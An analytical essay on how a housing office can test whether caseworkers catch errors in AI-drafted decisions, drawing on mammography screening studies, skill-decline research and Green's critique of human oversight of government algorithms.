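Breast cancer screening offers the best evidence on whether test scores match performance at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. According to Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in daily work and 12% in the session. They add that the two settings also differed in ways other than how common cancer was, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

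Reviewers can also do worse in a test than at work. For *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others they had not. On average, the radiologists had done significantly better in the clinic and had differed less from one another there. No patient's care depended on their answers in the laboratory, which may have made them less careful. An office therefore cannot estimate performance at work by deducting a fixed number of points from a test score, because reviewers may do better or worse at work than in the test.

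A test could rank people correctly even if it gets their level wrong. Miglioretti and colleagues gave each of 83 US radiologists one of four sets of 109 mammograms and compared their scores with their records in clinical practice. Some radiologists also read a fifth set two years later. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 means that the test and the clinic rank everyone in the same order and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. Over all the sets, agreement for detection was only 0.15, which could easily be due to chance.

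The composition of the test seemed to matter. The figure was 0.46 for the two sets that had only 15 cancers, a third of them subtle, and close to zero for the sets with 30 cancers. So the tests that were more like ordinary screening better predicted performance in ordinary screening, although few radiologists took each set and the 0.46 could plausibly be anything from 0.16 to 0.69.

Part of the weakness comes from the clinical records. The radiologists whose detection rates the researchers could estimate had seen an average of 26 cancers each in three years, so chance alone could move a radiologist's clinical detection rate by about 13 percentage points in either direction. Even a perfect test would not agree closely with rates this uncertain.

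Tests may be better at picking out weak readers than at ranking the rest. *Breast imaging readers’ performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme* (Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues, 2025) concludes that scores on PERFORMS, a test for people who read mammograms, can reflect proficiency in real screening. It also identifies a few participants, 2.7%, with extremely low cancer detection. Among 452 readers in England, those with unusually low PERFORMS scores found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real screening, compared with 7.9 for the others. The difference is real, but many low scorers must have done as well at work as their colleagues.

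These results suggest that planting a few difficult errors in the caseworkers' normal queue is a better test than giving them twenty drafts, half of them wrong, in a training room. In the queue, caseworkers still have a quota and interruptions, and errors are still rare. However, some may recognise a planted draft, as some of Houston's forensic analysts did.

### Errors nobody thought to plant

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports a test in which several AI systems looked for 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. Because the reviewers were AI systems, the scores are weak evidence about human reviewers. Litvak also acknowledges that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with the errors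 in real papers, a limitation that applies to any test built from invented errors.

Omissions are a particular problem because the output gives no hint of them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with AI-written legal documents, contrasts omissions with errors such as invented citations. A lawyer can look up a citation, but has to redo the research to discover that a draft ignores an important precedent. Falk has the same problem when the AI overlooks an eviction date, since she can find the date only by reading the landlord's letter herself.

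The paper then argues that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents, because a judgment about one does not carry over to another. This seems too strong for an office that handles thousands of similar drafts. An auditor cannot infer from one draft that the next is correct, but can estimate how often drafts omit an eviction date and how often caseworkers notice the omission. The objection is much harder to answer for a law firm writing a single unusual brief.

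Repeated tests can also narrow what people look for. In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, students searched for two targets, but every extra display contained the same one. Students got better at finding that target in the ordinary displays, but no better at finding the other. In a later experiment, the researchers tracked eye movements and found that students looked first at letters resembling the target that had appeared most often in the extra displays. Students did not become significantly worse at finding the other target. Still, an office that plants mostly back payments may train its caseworkers to open the bank statement and skip the tenancy agreement.

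A new version of the AI can make the whole list of errors obsolete. Suppose the supplier fixes the misread wages, but the new version starts counting the pension of a grandparent who lives elsewhere as household income. The caseworkers could still catch 90% of planted back payments while missing every new error.

The auditor can look for errors missing from the list by re-deciding a random sample of the new version's drafts. If 300 drafts contain no unlisted error, the auditor can be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than 1% of drafts. Re-deciding 300 drafts at 25 minutes each takes 125 hours. Even then, unlisted errors could affect nearly 360 families a quarter, because the office handles 36,000 drafts in that time.

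### When there is no agreed answer

A test needs an answer key, and even in cancer screening there is more than one possible key. A radiologist may call a woman back because of a suspicious shadow that turns out to be harmless. That recall is a false alarm if the key is whether she had cancer, but correct if the key is what a careful radiologist should do with that image. Miglioretti and colleagues scored the tests both ways, using a panel of three specialists to decide which recalls were appropriate.

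Some housing cases are disputed in the same way. For example, two friends may share a flat, a bank account and most of their meals, and how the rules treat them depends on whether they count as one household. The auditor leaves out cases on which the outside experts disagree, so the reviewer could pass the test without anyone learning how she handles them.

The auditor can still find out whether the AI is deciding these cases for the caseworkers. She can take twenty disputed applications and prepare two drafts of each, one that grants support and one that refuses it. For each application, five of ten caseworkers, chosen at random, see the draft that grants support, and the other five see the refusal. If caseworkers approve 80% of the grants and 80% of the refusals, the outcome depends mainly on the draft and hardly at all on the file. This test needs no answer key, but it cannot show which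 decision was right.

Unfair treatment may be invisible in any single decision. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting single outputs as they appear from longer-term oversight, which often relies on data combined over days or weeks. Their example of the latter is monitoring fairness between groups. At the housing office, the rules may allow a late application if there is a good reason. Suppose the AI accepts 60% of late applications written in fluent German and 40% of those in broken German, though the reasons are similar. Falk sees the drafts one at a time and may not notice the difference. Each refusal is defensible, so no answer key would mark it as an error.

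Someone with access to all the decisions can find the pattern fairly easily. With 100 late applications in each group, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 comparisons. The office should have an analyst check for discrimination rather than count Falk's approval as that check.

### Skill that fades

Falk learned to recognise back payments by deciding applications herself for years before the AI arrived. If she now only reviews, she may gradually lose that skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that the better an AI system becomes, the less practice its overseers get and the less able they are to notice its errors. Its example is a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years without writing any and becomes worse at noticing what is missing.

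The article offers little direct measurement of this loss, but researchers reported some in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology in 2025. They studied experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. After their clinics introduced AI that points out such growths, the doctors found them in a smaller share of the examinations they did without AI than they had before.

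That study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so its result could have other explanations. The patients may have differed between the periods, or the doctors may have had more examinations to fit into a day. The result also concerns doctors working without the AI, so it does not show that they became worse at noticing when the AI was wrong, though this would be a reasonable worry.

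An office can check for the same decline by repeating the companion test, in which caseworkers decide applications without a draft. If they find all ten eviction dates this year but only six next year, in files of similar difficulty, they are probably losing the skill. The World Economic Forum article recommends working regularly without the AI, as pilots do without the autopilot. A few mornings of this a month would give the caseworkers practice and the office test results.

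With ten planted errors a month across the office, a fall in the hit rate from 90% to 80% over a year would probably go unnoticed until the next full test. Falk's score describes her work under the conditions of the test, so it should be recorded with the date, the version of the AI and the quota she was working under.

### What testing does to the office

The full test of ten caseworkers takes about 240 hours, almost 6% of the time they spend on reviews in a quarter. The caseworkers spend 39 hours on the test files, the three outside experts spend 150 hours in total (25 minutes each per application, for 120 applications), and re-deciding the overridden drafts takes another 50. This total leaves out the work of building the errors. Most of the time goes to finding out the right answers, so an office that already has well-checked old cases can run the test in much less time.

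The money spent on planting errors might do more good if spent on a second review. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting catch trials, cases the organisers already know contain cancer, did not improve detection over having two people screen the images. Of the two methods, only planting errors would let an office measure how many its reviewers catch. But an office that already has good reason to think its reviewers miss many errors, and wants only to catch more, should compare the cost of planting errors with the cost of a second review.

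Staff may also come to distrust the office. Caseworkers who think managers are setting traps could start rejecting anything slightly odd, which would raise the false alarm rate and delay payments. They might stop admitting to real mistakes, and the auditor would lose one of the best sources of realistic errors for the next test. Besides announcing the programme, the office should promise not to discipline anyone over their results on a handful of planted drafts.

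A manager can also use a bad result to blame the reviewers for a job that nobody could do well. If Falk misses three planted errors on a day when she had 90 drafts, she can be blamed because her name is on the approvals, even though she did not set the quota. Comparing results across reviewers gives some protection against this. If one caseworker out of ten misses most eviction dates, the office should talk to that caseworker, but if nearly all of them do, the cause is probably the screen, the workload or the AI's draft, which are management's responsibility.

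### Whether imperfect review is better than none

Blame is central to a broader criticism of human review in Green (2021), *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about human oversight of government algorithms, and concludes that they rest on an untested assumption that people can provide this oversight. Most of the research he reviews suggests that they cannot do so reliably. For instance, police in London judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and judges in several parts of the United States often overrode advice to release defendants, which raised detention rates.

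Green then argues that ineffective oversight does harm of its own. An agency with doubts about an algorithm can still justify adopting it on the grounds that a person will catch its errors. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who approved the result.

Green's main example of blame is a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on a face recognition match that was clearly incorrect. The companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief disciplined a detective and a commanding officer, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have done better, but holds the people who chose the system more responsible. He argues that leaders who have no evidence that staff can oversee an algorithm should not be able to blame staff for failing to do so.

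He proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm in important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable and provide evidence that people can oversee it. Researchers would first run quick, cheap experiments with members of the public, and then experiments with the staff who would use the system. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's case, and the agency would keep monitoring the review afterwards. Under this rule, Falk's office would have tested its reviewers with planted errors before it bought the software.

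For Green, even a perfect score by reviewers would not show that a system should be used. Reviewers can correct a wrong output, but they cannot make it right to use a system that violates people's rights however accurate it is. He warns that effective review could even make such a system harder to oppose. Falk's hit rate does not settle whether a city should have a machine draft refusals of housing support at all.

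The opposing view is that imperfect review still removes some errors. Allegheny County's call workers investigated many of the families whose risk scores were wrongly low. Green mentions this finding briefly before turning to contrary evidence. At the housing office, caseworkers who catch only 40% of the 36 overlooked eviction dates in a quarter still help about 14 families, who would lose that help if the office stopped the review.

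Green does not want to stop it either. He says explicitly that the answer is not to let algorithms run alone. The disagreement is about whether a weak review can justify having the system, and the 14 families do not decide that, because caseworkers without the AI might have found all 36 dates. His claim about false security is also partly a factual one, which he supports with court decisions and individual cases and not with measurements of how agencies behave. For a particular office, an auditor can look for evidence on both:

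| Question | Where to look | Supports Green's criticism | Supports keeping the AI with its review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the review remove more errors than it adds? | Planted errors and a re-decided sample of overrides | It spoils more drafts than it repairs | It clearly reduces the errors |
| Did the office do better without the AI? | A re-decided sample of decisions from before the AI | Caseworkers made fewer harmful errors | They made more, or families waited much longer |
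| Did the promise of review weaken other safeguards? | Audit plans, budgets and supplier contracts | The office cut its audits or accepted a worse product | The other safeguards stayed in place |
| Who had to change after earlier errors? | Records of complaints and corrections | Only the reviewers | The supplier and the managers too |

The second question is the most important and the most expensive to answer. If caseworkers alone got 2% of decisions wrong and the AI with its review got 1% wrong, an auditor would need to re-decide about 2,300 applications from each arrangement for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 5% and 1%, about 280 from each would be enough. An office can afford the smaller sample, so it can find out whether the AI has made decisions much better or much worse. If the difference is smaller, the choice will depend more on waiting times, cost and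 which errors do the most harm.
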